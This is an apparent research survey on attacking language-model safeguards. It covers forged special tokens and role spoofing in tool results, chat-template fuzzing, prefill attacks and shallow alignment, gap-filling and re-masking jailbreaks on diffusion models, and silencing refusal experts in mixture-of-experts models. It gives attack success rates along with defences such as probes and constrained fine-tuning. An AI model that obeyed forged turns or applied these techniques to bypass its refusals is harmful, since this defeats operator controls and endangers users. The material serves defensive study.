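
The same mistake occurred in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Zhan, Song and colleagues found in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) that vLLM turned marker text inside a user's message or a tool result into real special tokens, and they measured how much this conversion helps an attacker.

Their attacker controls one tool result that an agent reads, and forges an operator's turn in it that orders the agent to call a harmful tool. The researchers gave the model exactly the same text in two ways, with the markers either as real special tokens or split into ordinary ones. Splitting adds 7 to 33 tokens, which could affect the model by itself. They therefore added the same number of tokens to the version with real markers, by splitting ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result. The value of a real marker is then

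gap = success rate with real markers − success rate with split markers

The table shows the results on 400 cases per model. The last column gives results for the same injection with plain words such as "System" in place of the markers.

| Model | Real markers | Split markers | Gap (points) | Plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 58.2 | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 60.0 | 0.0% |
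| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 58.6 | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 8.1 | 20.4% |

On three of the models, the attack depended mostly on the real token. On Qwen3-8B, split markers worked almost as well, so a server that never converts user text into real tokens would hardly protect it. The model's reasoning seems to be part of the cause. Switching it off cut the success rate of split markers from 75% to 36%, while real markers worked as well as before. Reasoning helped models resist cipher attacks, but here it apparently helped the model identify a forged turn from its text alone and obey it.

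On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out complete multi-step tasks, real markers also raised the success rate, by 10 points on Qwen3-8B and 7 points on Qwen3-32B.

The markers appear to get their influence from chat training. In each of three pairs of models the researchers compared, the chat-trained version responded more strongly to real markers, relative to split ones, than the base version did. They suggest that the model learns to treat a special token's embedding as a signal that a new speaker has begun, because special tokens appear in chat training only at genuine boundaries. When they replaced that embedding in Llama-3.1 with the one for the nearest ordinary token, the attack still succeeded 98% of the time. This helps explain why MetaBreak can work without special tokens.

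### Tool markers that the standard setting misses

Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, provides a tokenizer setting that splits special tokens in text into ordinary ones. It only works on tokens the developer has declared special. Many developers declare the main speaker markers special but add the markers for tool use as ordinary vocabulary entries, which the setting doesn't split.

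Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which share 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these configurations, used by 255 of the models, the setting missed between 1 and 19 tokens that an attacker could insert. These tokens mark the start or end of a tool call, a tool's result or the model's reasoning. The affected models include Qwen3, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, but the setting misses none in Llama-3.1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

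The 255 models have the gap in their configuration, but the researchers tested attacks on only four. They forged a tool result using only the missed tokens, and the attack succeeded 9 to 20 percentage points more often when the model received those as real tokens. It still succeeded 18 to 51 points less often than a forged operator turn with real markers. The standard setting therefore blocks the more dangerous attack but leaves a weaker one possible in the channel that carries untrusted web pages and emails.

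### Ordinary text that passes for a marker

Companies that serve closed models can keep real special tokens out of tool results, but this doesn't solve the problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks in which every forged marker reached the model as ordinary text. In role spoofing, text from one source is made to look like text from another, such as a web page that imitates a user message.

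The researchers forged a continued conversation inside a tool result, including a new request that appeared to come from the user. An agent might refuse or fail a task no matter who asks for it, so they also had the real user make the same requests for comparison. The table shows how often each agent carried out the attacker's task in AgentDojo's office setting.

| Model | Real user asks | Forged user asks | Forged rate as a share of real rate |
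|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |

The figure above 100% for Claude Opus 5 is within the margin of error. In a second test, the researchers drew the user's and the attacker's tasks from the same pool of 24 everyday jobs. The attack succeeded at least 98% of the time on five of the six models and 72.5% on the sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

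The attacker in these tests could insert any characters into the tool result, but many tools escape special characters, rewriting them so they can't be mistaken for formatting. Small changes in how a tool presents its output can decide whether the attack works. With AgentDojo's standard escaping, GPT-5.4 still followed the forged user 87% as often as the real one, but the attack failed on Claude Opus 5. When the tool returned its results in JSON, another common format, Opus 5 followed the forged user 84% as often as the real one.

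Some jailbreaks need more than role spoofing. A web page that poses as the user gets the user's authority, so it might get an agent to forward private emails. But it couldn't get the ending of the detective novel from an assistant that refuses to tell any user. For that, it would have to pose as the operator and lift the rule, or be combined with another jailbreak.

### Why models accept the forgery

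A safe rule for identifying the speaker is easy to state: find the last real special token and read the name after it. Edelman and colleagues prove that even a tiny two-layer transformer can follow this rule, but that training doesn't have to produce it. A model can also use the style of the words, since short instructions usually come from users and blocks of data from tools. For each word x, the evidence from style is

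ℓ(x) = log(probability of x in user messages / probability of x in tool output)

Write C for the average of this number over nearby words. Let r be +1 if the latest speaker label says "user" and −1 if it says "tool". In simplified form, the model then computes

score = (1 − w) × C + w × r

and treats the text as the user's if the score is positive. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is how much the model relies on labels rather than style.

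Suppose a tool result contains text that sounds like a user, with C = 0.9. The real label gives r = −1. If the label's weight w is 0.2, the score is 0.72 − 0.2 = 0.52, and the model mistakes the text for a user's. If w is 0.8, the score is 0.18 − 0.8 = −0.62, and the model correctly identifies the text as a tool's. But if the attacker adds a forged "user" marker and the model accepts it, r becomes +1 and the score is positive for any value of w.

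| What the model relies on | Misleading style | Imitation markers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Fooled | Correct | Fooled |
| Any marker, real or imitation | Correct | Fooled | Fooled |
| Real markers only | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Ordinary training conversations contain no forged speaker markers. A model that treats such markers as real and a model that ignores them give the same answers on that data, so training on it does not favour the safer model.

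The researchers asked real models whether a snippet had come from a tool, to see which cues the models use. Forged markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading style hardly ever did. Misleading style fooled GPT-5.4 more often than forged markers did. The results changed with the wording of the question, so they give only a rough picture of each model.

The team also trained small models on artificial conversations to study how the habit develops. After the equivalent of chat training, the models relied on style to identify the speaker. Further training to resist misleading style made them rely on markers instead, but they accepted forged markers as well as real ones, and an attack that combined both cues still worked.

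The same thing happened with a full-sized model. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading style and another to resist imitation markers. The table shows how often each copy correctly identified the source of a snippet when tested on forgeries that weren't in the training data.

| Test | Before | Trained against misleading style | Trained against imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|
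| No forgery | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading style | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitations of other markers | 0% | 36% | 100% |

Each kind of training almost completely fixed the problem it targeted and did little for the other. This may explain why recent models resist many older injections but remain vulnerable to role spoofing. However, the model only had to name a source in the test, so the results don't show how well a retrained agent would resist an attack during a task.

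### How much refusal depends on the template

Refusal can also weaken when the format changes without a forged speaker, as with the stray space at the end of the template. In *TEMPLATEFUZZ*, Shen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) searched for such changes by fuzzing, a software-testing method that makes many changes to a valid input and looks for failures. They tested twelve open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench.

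Eleven of the models complied with fewer than 3% of the requests under the normal template. The average compliance rate was 90.5% with the best of 100 altered templates for each model. The models kept their other abilities, and the six smaller ones lost less than three percentage points of accuracy on general-knowledge questions. Llama-2-7B refused every request under its normal template. The next table shows its results when the program could alter only one part of the template.

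| Part of the template altered | Attack success rate with the best template |
|---|---|
| System prompt | 29% |
| User and assistant messages | 60% |
| Speaker labels | 27% |
| Markers between messages | 55% |
| Cue that starts the model's answer | 56% |
| All five | 96% |

Changes to the system prompt, the messages or the opening cue can also introduce new wording that encourages an answer, so the results for speaker labels and markers are better evidence that refusal depends on the format. In a check against human labels, the rule-based judge wrongly counted 8% of refusals as successes, which is too few to explain most of these success rates.

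A cruder attack deleted the template altogether. It succeeded on 6% to 73% of requests to the six smaller models, but it made some of them perform much worse. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell by 30 points, and it sometimes repeated itself endlessly.

Anyone who runs an open model can rewrite its template. Some companies have also let customers supply parts of the template through a programming interface, and Shen and colleagues cite Microsoft's GPT-3.5 service as an example. A person using a chat website can't change the template and can only imitate one inside a message. This weaker attack still succeeded on 80% to 100% of requests to five commercial models that are now old, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

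Someone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals in other ways, such as deleting the refusal direction, so altering the chat template gives them little extra power. Altered templates matter more to companies that build products on open models, because an engineer who edits the template for an unrelated reason could weaken the model's safety without noticing.

### Repairs in the server and in the model

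The serving software can stop user text from becoming real special tokens without retraining the model. Zhan and colleagues built an encoder that processes trusted and untrusted text separately and never converts markers in the untrusted part, including the tool markers that the Hugging Face setting misses. It did not change any of the 545 harmless AgentDojo tool outputs they checked. Agents completed 69% of ordinary tasks with it and 65% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The method requires the server to identify which parts of the input are untrusted.

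The researchers then let the attacker adapt by trying over a hundred alternative spellings of the markers on each model. The table shows the attacker's best success rate on new cases.

| Model | No defence | Defence, six preset spellings | Defence, wide search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |

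On every model except Qwen3-8B, the best spelling replaced the markers with ordinary tokens that had similar embeddings. Finding these tokens requires the model's weights, so the method works against open models but not directly against closed ones. The encoder is still worth using because it stops the simplest attack with almost no overhead, but it can't correct what the model has learned.

A server can also look for signs that the model has misidentified the speaker, because it has a record of where each piece of text came from. Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model who had sent a passage. This caught every successful forgery until the attacker added an instruction telling the model to answer that everything came from a tool. The detection rate then fell to 25% on Qwen3.5-27B and 0% on Gemma 4 31B.

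They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to predict whether each token came from a tool. They trained it on conversations made of random tokens, so it couldn't learn to judge by style. If the probe finds that part of a tool result looks to the model like a user's message, the server can flag it. The probe caught every forgery in the same test, with or without the added instruction, and raised no false alarms on 1,000 clean conversations. In a wider set of tests on both models, it could detect over 99% of the attacks that had fooled the model at least once in eight tries, again with no false alarms.

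The probe runs beside the model and leaves its weights unchanged, but using it requires access to the model's activations. It also detects only role spoofing, so it misses cases where a web page openly gives an order and the agent obeys while correctly treating it as a web page. The researchers did not test attacks optimized against the probe.

Getting the model to ignore imitation markers requires retraining, and the Qwen results suggest that the training examples must cover both style and markers. Some researchers have also proposed changing the model's design by adding a source label to every token's embedding. Edelman and colleagues note that such designs have resisted prompt injection better in tests, but those tests didn't include forged special tokens. Fixing refusals that fail when the template changes also requires training, probably on a wider range of formats. Lin and colleagues'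 training against the extra space had limited success, which suggests that adding a few formats won't be enough.

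## Refusals that depend on the first words of an answer

MetaBreak's forged assistant turn leads a model to continue as if it had already agreed to help. Prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's real answer, has the same effect without a forged turn. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that prefilling works because of shallow safety alignment, meaning that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer and leaves the rest almost unchanged.

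### Why a model continues what it has begun

For a model that writes from left to right, the probability of a particular answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(opening) × P(rest, given the opening)

Suppose a model has been trained not to reveal the ending of a detective novel. When a user asks for the ending, the model begins its answer with "The murderer is" in 0.1% of conversations. After that opening, it names the murderer 95% of the time. The model looks safe because it gives the ending away in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But the training has only made the opening less likely, so if the user supplies those words, the model still names the murderer 95% of the time.

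Qi and colleagues give two reasons why training leaves the second factor high. The people who write sample answers don't write ones that start to help with a crime and then refuse. Later training scores the model's own answers, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening that could earn a low score. The model has also learned from pretraining that a text that starts answering a question usually continues to answer it.

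The same dependence on opening words can also make a model safer. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 69% of 330 requests from HEx-PHI, a public test set. Starting its answers with a stock refusal phrase cut the rate to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The rate for Gemma-7B's base version fell from 85% to between 1% and 14%. A developer can therefore make a model look largely safe by teaching it a few opening words. The chat versions of both models opened with stock refusals in about 96% of the tests.

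*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that the problem extends beyond an answer's first words. It traces shallow alignment to a model's general tendency to stay consistent with the text so far, and finds that harmful text can redirect an answer even after a refusal has begun.

### Measuring the depth of safety training

To see how far into an answer safety training reaches, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each HEx-PHI request. They gave these answers to a safety-trained model and to its base model, and compared the two models' predictions for each next token. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which at position k is

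KL_k = Σ P_safe(v) × log(P_safe(v) / P_base(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and both probabilities depend on the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. If the two models make identical predictions, the divergence is zero. The table gives an invented example with two possible tokens at each position.

| Position | Safety-trained model | Base model | KL divergence |
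|---|---|---|---|
| First word | "Sorry" 90%, "The" 10% | "Sorry" 10%, "The" 90% | 1.76 |
| After "The murderer is the" | "butler" 80%, "cook" 20% | "butler" 75%, "cook" 25% | 0.007 |

For both Llama-2 and Gemma, the divergence between the safety-trained model and one that never learned to refuse was much higher over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later. Once the answer is under way, the two models seem to predict nearly the same words. This evidence is only suggestive, because later words in any text tend to be easier to predict, which leaves less room for two models' predictions to differ.

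Prefilling the start of a harmful answer is a more direct test. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered harmfully close to 0% of the time with no tokens supplied, 42% with the first five tokens supplied, and 57% with the first 40, as judged by GPT-4.

Shallow alignment also helps to explain several other attacks. Programs that search for gibberish strings usually look for one that makes the model likely to start its answer by agreeing. Unusual sampling settings sometimes cause a model to skip its refusal by chance. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the success rate of attacks on Llama-2 from 1.5% to 88% in six training steps, and the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens.

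But changing the first token isn't always enough to get harmful help. In Li and colleagues' tests with broken words, about half of the answers whose first token switched from refusing to complying still gave none. An opening phrase that restates the request probably commits a model much more firmly than one word does.

### Training on recoveries from a bad start

Qi and colleagues first tried to repair this by supplying the missing examples. They wrote 256 training examples of refusals to harmful requests. Half refused at once, and the rest refused after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on these examples, mixed with ordinary requests and the model's own earlier answers to them so that it would stay useful.

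| Attack | Success rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized gibberish (AdvBench requests) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings (MaliciousInstruct requests) | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The repair made the model only slightly less useful. Its answers beat those of an older reference model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. The repair also helped against gibberish strings, even though the training data contained none. This supports the idea that the attacks share a cause. But the openings supplied in the test were all shorter than the longest ones in training.

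In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2-9B the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer, and it refused to continue in about 1% of cases or fewer. A version trained on recoveries refused in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the test set. So training on recoveries moved the point of failure deeper into the answer but did not remove it. The researchers identified refusals by searching the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases, so they could have missed answers that turned harmless without one.

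Few attackers would supply 500 tokens of harmful text, because they would first have to obtain it. Zhang and colleagues got theirs by fine-tuning an OpenAI model to misbehave. Openings this long are better seen as a test of whether a model recognizes harm wherever it appears.

### Protecting the first tokens during fine-tuning

The second repair is for companies that let customers fine-tune a model. If safety depends on the first few tokens, the company can slow down changes to those tokens and let the rest of the answer change freely. For each token in a training answer, Qi and colleagues compare the probability from the original model with the probability from the model in training:

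Δ = log P_original − log P_new

They then multiply the usual training signal for that token by

w = 2 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

At the start the two models are the same, so Δ is 0, w is 1 and training proceeds as normal. As training makes a token more likely under the new model, Δ becomes negative and w shrinks, faster when β is larger. The researchers set β to 2 for the second to fifth tokens and to 0.1 from the sixth. If training has made a token seven times as likely as it was, 4% of the training signal is left at the third position and 90% at the twentieth.

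The table shows attack success rates after fine-tuning on four kinds of data. The data in the second row taught the model that it was a completely obedient assistant. The backdoor in the third row is the kind a dishonest customer might plant.

| Training data | Llama-2, ordinary | Llama-2, constrained | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
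| Obedient identity | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Backdoor, tested with its trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| Harmless summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

The constraint lowered performance only slightly on most tasks, though Llama-2 scored 37% instead of 42% after training on a set of school mathematics problems. The attacks tested came from earlier work, and a customer who knew about the constraint could try to teach the harmful behaviour from the sixth token on. The constraint also works only if the company runs the training, so it can't protect a model that anyone can download.

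Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, protect particular words instead of positions. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with its safety-trained version and identified the 50 tokens whose probability rose most in safety training, many of them common words in refusals. Making these tokens more likely throughout an answer cut the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while boosting random tokens left it at 35%. Banning the 50 tokens raised it only to 41.5%. The words are enough to produce refusals, but the small effect of banning them is weaker evidence that safety depends on them alone. The test used only harmful requests, and a model pushed towards these words would probably refuse harmless ones too.

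Their method keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original on these tokens at every position. Because alignment is shallow, however, the original model also becomes less likely to refuse when it processes a training example containing a harmful answer, which makes it a poor reference. The method therefore also uses the original model's output with the request hidden. Across the four models tested, attack success rates after fine-tuning were 6% to 9% on one set of harmful requests and 14% to 30% on another.

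### Whether newer models are still shallow

Most open-weight models were still vulnerable to prefilling in early 2026. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 models from six developers on 179 clearly harmful requests, using 23 kinds of opening with five versions of each. They counted an answer as a success only if two judges both rated it as strong help with the request.

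With the best single kind of opening, the attack succeeded on 74% of requests to GLM-4.7 and on over 90% of requests to Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Counting a request as a success if any of the 23 kinds worked raised the rate to nearly 100% for almost every model. That measure allows 115 tries per request, so the researchers also sent each request 115 times without an opening. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of these requests, so repetition alone explains much of its result. Kimi-K2-Thinking refused far more consistently without the openings, and they accounted for most of its increase.

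Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones. Some models that reason before they answer resisted better, and the combined success rate against Qwen3-Next Thinking was 75%. But openings written for a particular model raised success rates further. For gpt-oss, the researchers left the reasoning part empty and supplied the start of the final answer.

Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in a closed model, Claude Sonnet 4, which became less likely to refuse as the harmful opening of an answer grew longer. It refused fewer than 25% of AdvBench requests after 100 tokens of a harmful answer. gpt-oss did worse, with a refusal rate below 10% after only 25 tokens.

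Training can make refusals persist further into an answer, but the effect varies between models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to decide whether to refuse before it writes its reply. To test whether that decision holds, the researchers forced the model to decide to refuse, then supplied the start of a harmful reply. The trained Llama model kept refusing after short openings and weakened gradually as they grew longer. Qwen3 gained little from the training, and with longer openings it did no better than an untrained copy. The defence is designed for attackers who control only the user's messages, not for those who can write part of the model's answer.

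Whether users can prefill a closed model's answers depends on the service. According to Qi and colleagues, Anthropic offered prefilling on Claude in 2024 as a way to steer the model's answers, and Zhang found in tests that it still worked on Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025. Singh (2026) states in *Re-Mask and Redirect* that services for left-to-right models don't offer prefilling, but cites no provider's documentation, and Zhang's results are evidence that at least one service offered it a few months earlier. Withdrawing the feature would stop the direct attack, but users could still ask the model to begin with certain words or use gibberish that makes such an opening likely.

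A company that has to keep the feature can check the answer while the model is writing it. Zhang and colleagues noticed that models strongly associate refusing with the template tokens that introduce the assistant's answer, because safety training nearly always puts refusals right after them. They inserted these tokens again every 100 tokens and let the model write a few words. If it started to refuse, the server stopped the answer. This restored Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95%, even after 500 tokens of harmful text.

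A second version judges whether the answer is harmful by applying a linear probe, like the one for role spoofing, to the inserted tokens. It stopped nearly all harmful answers at depths of up to 2,500 tokens and hardly any harmless ones. It also worked on a DeepSeek model that often failed to refuse when given the chance, so the model's activations still distinguished harmful from harmless text while it was writing the harmful text. Like other checks run on the server, it protects only models that attackers can't run themselves.

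### How a diffusion model writes

A diffusion language model doesn't write from left to right, so the first word of its answer isn't necessarily generated first. The model starts with the request and a row of masks, which are placeholders for the tokens of the answer. It predicts a token for every mask at once, keeps the predictions with the highest confidence scores, and repeats this for the remaining masks. This is called masked denoising.

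| Step | Answer so far |
|---|---|
| Start | □ □ □ □ □ □ |
| 1 | Sorry □ □ □ □ □ |
| 2 | Sorry I can't □ □ ending |
| 3 | Sorry I can't reveal the ending |

At each step the model uses the words on both sides of a gap. A user can therefore fix some words anywhere in a text and have the model fill in the rest, which is useful for rewriting one sentence or completing a form. The model can't change the fixed words. If M is the set of masked positions, it assigns the filled-in text the probability

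P(text) = product over t in M of P(token t, given the text around it)

In the detective-novel example, an attacker could ask for the ending and supply the answer "The murderer is □ □, who wanted □ □ □". A name and a motive fit the two- and three-word gaps and the text around them, but a refusal doesn't. This is a more powerful form of prefilling, because the attacker can fix words after a gap as well as before it. Safety training that teaches a model to begin with a refusal is little help here, because the attacker has already written the opening and other parts of the answer.

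### Answers with gaps to fill

In *The Devil Behind the Mask*, Wen, Qu and colleagues (2025) exploit this weakness with an attack called DIJA. Another language model turns each harmful request into a partly written answer with gaps, without disguising the request. They tested the attack on four open diffusion models using HarmBench. The table shows the results when GPT-4o wrote the partial answers.

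| Model | Plain request (classifier) | DIJA (classifier) | DIJA (refusal phrases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Instruct | 17.7% | 60.0% | 98.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 16.7% | 58.8% | 99.3% |
| Dream-Instruct | 0.0% | 60.5% | 99.0% |
| MMaDA-MixCoT | 29.0% | 47.3% | 99.0% |

The last column counts every answer without a refusal phrase as a success. DIJA leaves almost no room for such a phrase, so the classifier's figures are much more informative. The evidence is clearest for Dream, where none of the earlier attacks in the same test succeeded on more than 7% of requests.

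Wen's team also blames parallel writing, arguing that a left-to-right model can detect a harmful continuation and stop, whereas a diffusion model fills many gaps at once and has no chance to stop. The prefilling results weaken this argument, because left-to-right models rarely stop either. The fixed text around the gaps is probably the more important difference.

Adding a safety reminder to the prompt did little to stop the attack. Wen and colleagues had more success training a model to answer such partly filled texts with a standard refusal, but they describe this as a first attempt.

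### Where diffusion models resist

Diffusion models withstand some attacks that work on left-to-right models. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, found that an attack using optimized gibberish succeeded on 16% of requests to LLaDA-1.5. Earlier work had reported about 50% for Llama-3-8B. Words agreeing to the request often appeared in LLaDA-1.5's early generation steps, but a refusal had replaced them by the end.

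To explain this, they define the distance D from safety as the probability that an answer sampled at a given step is unsafe. They assume that each step multiplies this distance by a factor α of less than 1, so that after n steps

D_final ≤ D_start × α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ

If α is 0.9 at every one of 32 steps, even an attack that starts with D = 1 ends with D at most 3%. If α is 0.99, the limit is 72%. In the experiments, the distance shrank for most older attacks. But the researchers counted an answer as safe if it contained a refusal phrase, so they measured whether such phrases returned rather than whether the answers were safe. The formula describes the pattern but doesn't explain its cause.

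One older attack kept its distance from safety high throughout. It rewords a request and places it inside a larger task, such as completing a table or a piece of code. Rewording alone succeeded on 9% of JailbreakBench requests to LLaDA, while the full attack succeeded on 63%. He et al. then dropped the rewording and used only the larger task, which they call context nesting. This succeeded on 86% of the requests to LLaDA, 87% to LLaDA-1.5 and 33% to Dream.

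Context nesting doesn't require control over the masks, so it also works through an ordinary chat window. The researchers tested it by hand on Gemini Diffusion, a closed model from Google. They got unsafe answers to 5 of 10 requests, but 10 requests are too few to estimate a success rate.

Gan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates*, found a way to make older attacks transfer to diffusion models. They jailbreak a left-to-right model and take its harmful answer. They then mask about 80% of the answer, along with any openly harmful words that are still visible, and have a diffusion model restore the text. The table compares this with sending the original attack, AutoDAN, straight to the diffusion model. The harmful answers came from Mistral-7B.

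| Diffusion model | AutoDAN sent directly | Masked answer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Instruct | 11.5% | 76.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 12.5% | 76.5% |
| Dream-Instruct | 6.5% | 76.5% |
| MMaDA-MixCoT | 0.8% | 61.3% |

The method improved on direct transfer in all 48 combinations of attack, source model, target model and test set. It worked best when the visible words were spread through the answer. When the same share of masks was placed in one block, the success rate on HarmBench was 58 percentage points lower. This supports the idea that nearby fixed words on both sides of a mask lead the model to complete the text.

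The practical danger is harder to judge, because the attacker must start with a harmful answer. The success rate measures whether the restored text is harmful, not whether it contains anything the attacker didn't already know. The attack would matter most if a diffusion model filled the gaps with better information than the model that supplied the answer could provide, but Gan and colleagues don't test this.

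### Undoing a refusal during denoising

Diffusion models normally don't change a token once they have kept it, so the agreeing words that disappeared in He's experiments were probably provisional guesses that the models hadn't yet kept. Singh found that safety-trained diffusion models settle on a refusal early. By step 16 of 64, LLaDA had kept an average of 8.5 refusal tokens, and the procedure has no step for revising them.

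His attack interrupts the process at that point, turns the beginning of the answer back into masks, writes an agreeing opening there and lets the model continue. On 159 HarmBench requests, it succeeded 76% of the time on LLaDA, 74% on LLaDA-1.5 and 82% on Dream. A different opening that didn't mention the topic raised the rates to between 92% and 98%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers.

Both parts of the attack are necessary. When Singh erased the refusal from LLaDA's answer without adding the opening, the model wrote nearly the same refusal again, and the attack succeeded 4% of the time. The attack succeeded 6% of the time when he added the opening but left the rest of the refusal in place. For comparison, ordinary prefilling with the same kind of opening succeeded on 72% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B.

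The attack also defeated A2D, a defence that trains a diffusion model to produce an end-of-text token wherever it would otherwise write something harmful. A2D cuts DIJA's success rate from over 80% to almost zero, but Singh's attack succeeded more often with A2D (90%) than without it (76%). He suggests that a written refusal leaves some words outside the erased part that pull the answer back towards refusing, while A2D's end-of-text tokens leave no such words.

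Singh also proposes detecting the attack by having the server record the tokens that the model favours at the start of its answer and raise an alarm if more than half of them differ after the interruption. This check caught all 50 attacks in his test and raised no false alarms. The result is promising, but it comes from one model, and 50 out of 50 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 93%. He argues that an attacker couldn't evade the check without restoring the refusal, but he didn't test an attack designed to evade it.

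An attacker also needs to change the text between steps. This is easy on a downloaded model, but an attacker running one could also leave out the detector, so the detector would be more useful to a company that runs the model for others. Singh points out that Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model, can show users its unfinished text at each step. An attacker would still need a way to change that text, though, and Singh doesn't demonstrate the attack on Mercury 2.

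The attack succeeded on 42% of requests about chemical and biological weapons and on at least 75% of requests in every other category. Singh suspects that developers gave models more safety training on chemical and biological weapons. If so, more training examples on the most dangerous subjects could offer partial protection even when an attacker can rewrite the start of an answer.

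## Safety behaviour held by a few experts

A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small part of its network for each token, made up of sub-networks called experts. If refusing depends on a few of these experts, an attacker could switch them off or steer a request around them.

### How a router chooses experts

In each layer of an ordinary language model, every token passes through the same block of calculations, called a feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces this block with many smaller ones, the experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token. All tokens still share the rest of the layer. The router and the experts learn how to divide the work during training, so nobody assigns subjects to the experts.

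The router gives each of the N experts a score z and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_N))

It then keeps only the k most probable experts, which is called top-k selection, and the layer adds up their outputs:

output = sum over the k chosen experts of wᵢ × Eᵢ(x)

Here x is the token's activation, Eᵢ(x) is expert i's output for x, and wᵢ is the expert's weight. In many models, the weights are the probabilities rescaled to add up to 1.

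The table gives an invented example with four experts and k = 2. Each expert's output is a single number instead of a long list. In the last column, someone has silenced expert A by making its score so low that the router never chooses it.

| Expert | Score | Probability | Expert's output | Normal weight | Weight with A silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 64% | 10 | 0.73 | – |
| B | 1 | 24% | 2 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
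| C | 0 | 9% | −4 | – | 0.27 |
| D | −1 | 3% | 6 | – | – |
| Layer's output | | | | 7.8 | 0.4 |

Silencing A removes its contribution and also sends the token to C, which would not otherwise have processed it. The next layer then receives a different activation, so its router may also choose different experts.

Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each, or 6,144 in total, and sends each token through 8 experts per layer. It uses only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters for each token, which reduces the compute needed to run it. Mixtral, an older model, has 32 layers with 8 experts each and sends each token through 2 per layer.

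### Silencing the experts behind refusals

*SAFEx* (2025) describes an early test of whether refusal depends on a few experts. The researchers counted how often each expert was active on harmful requests, and on the same requests rewritten as jailbreaks. They repeated the count on several random samples and kept only the experts that were among the most active in every sample. If an expert was kept for plain harmful requests but not for jailbreaks, they suspected that it controlled refusal. They then stopped the router from choosing the suspected experts.

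| Model | Experts silenced | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Refusal rate under jailbreaks, nothing silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 93.6% | 71.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 | 87.4% | 65.0% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 | 85.2% | 64.4% | 52.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 | 70.8% | 51.2% | 47.0% |

A drop of 22 points is large, given that the 12 experts are only 0.2% of those in Qwen3. The choice of experts mattered, because silencing 15 experts chosen without the repeated sampling lowered refusals by only 7 points. But with the 12 experts silenced, Qwen3 still refused nearly three quarters of the harmful requests.

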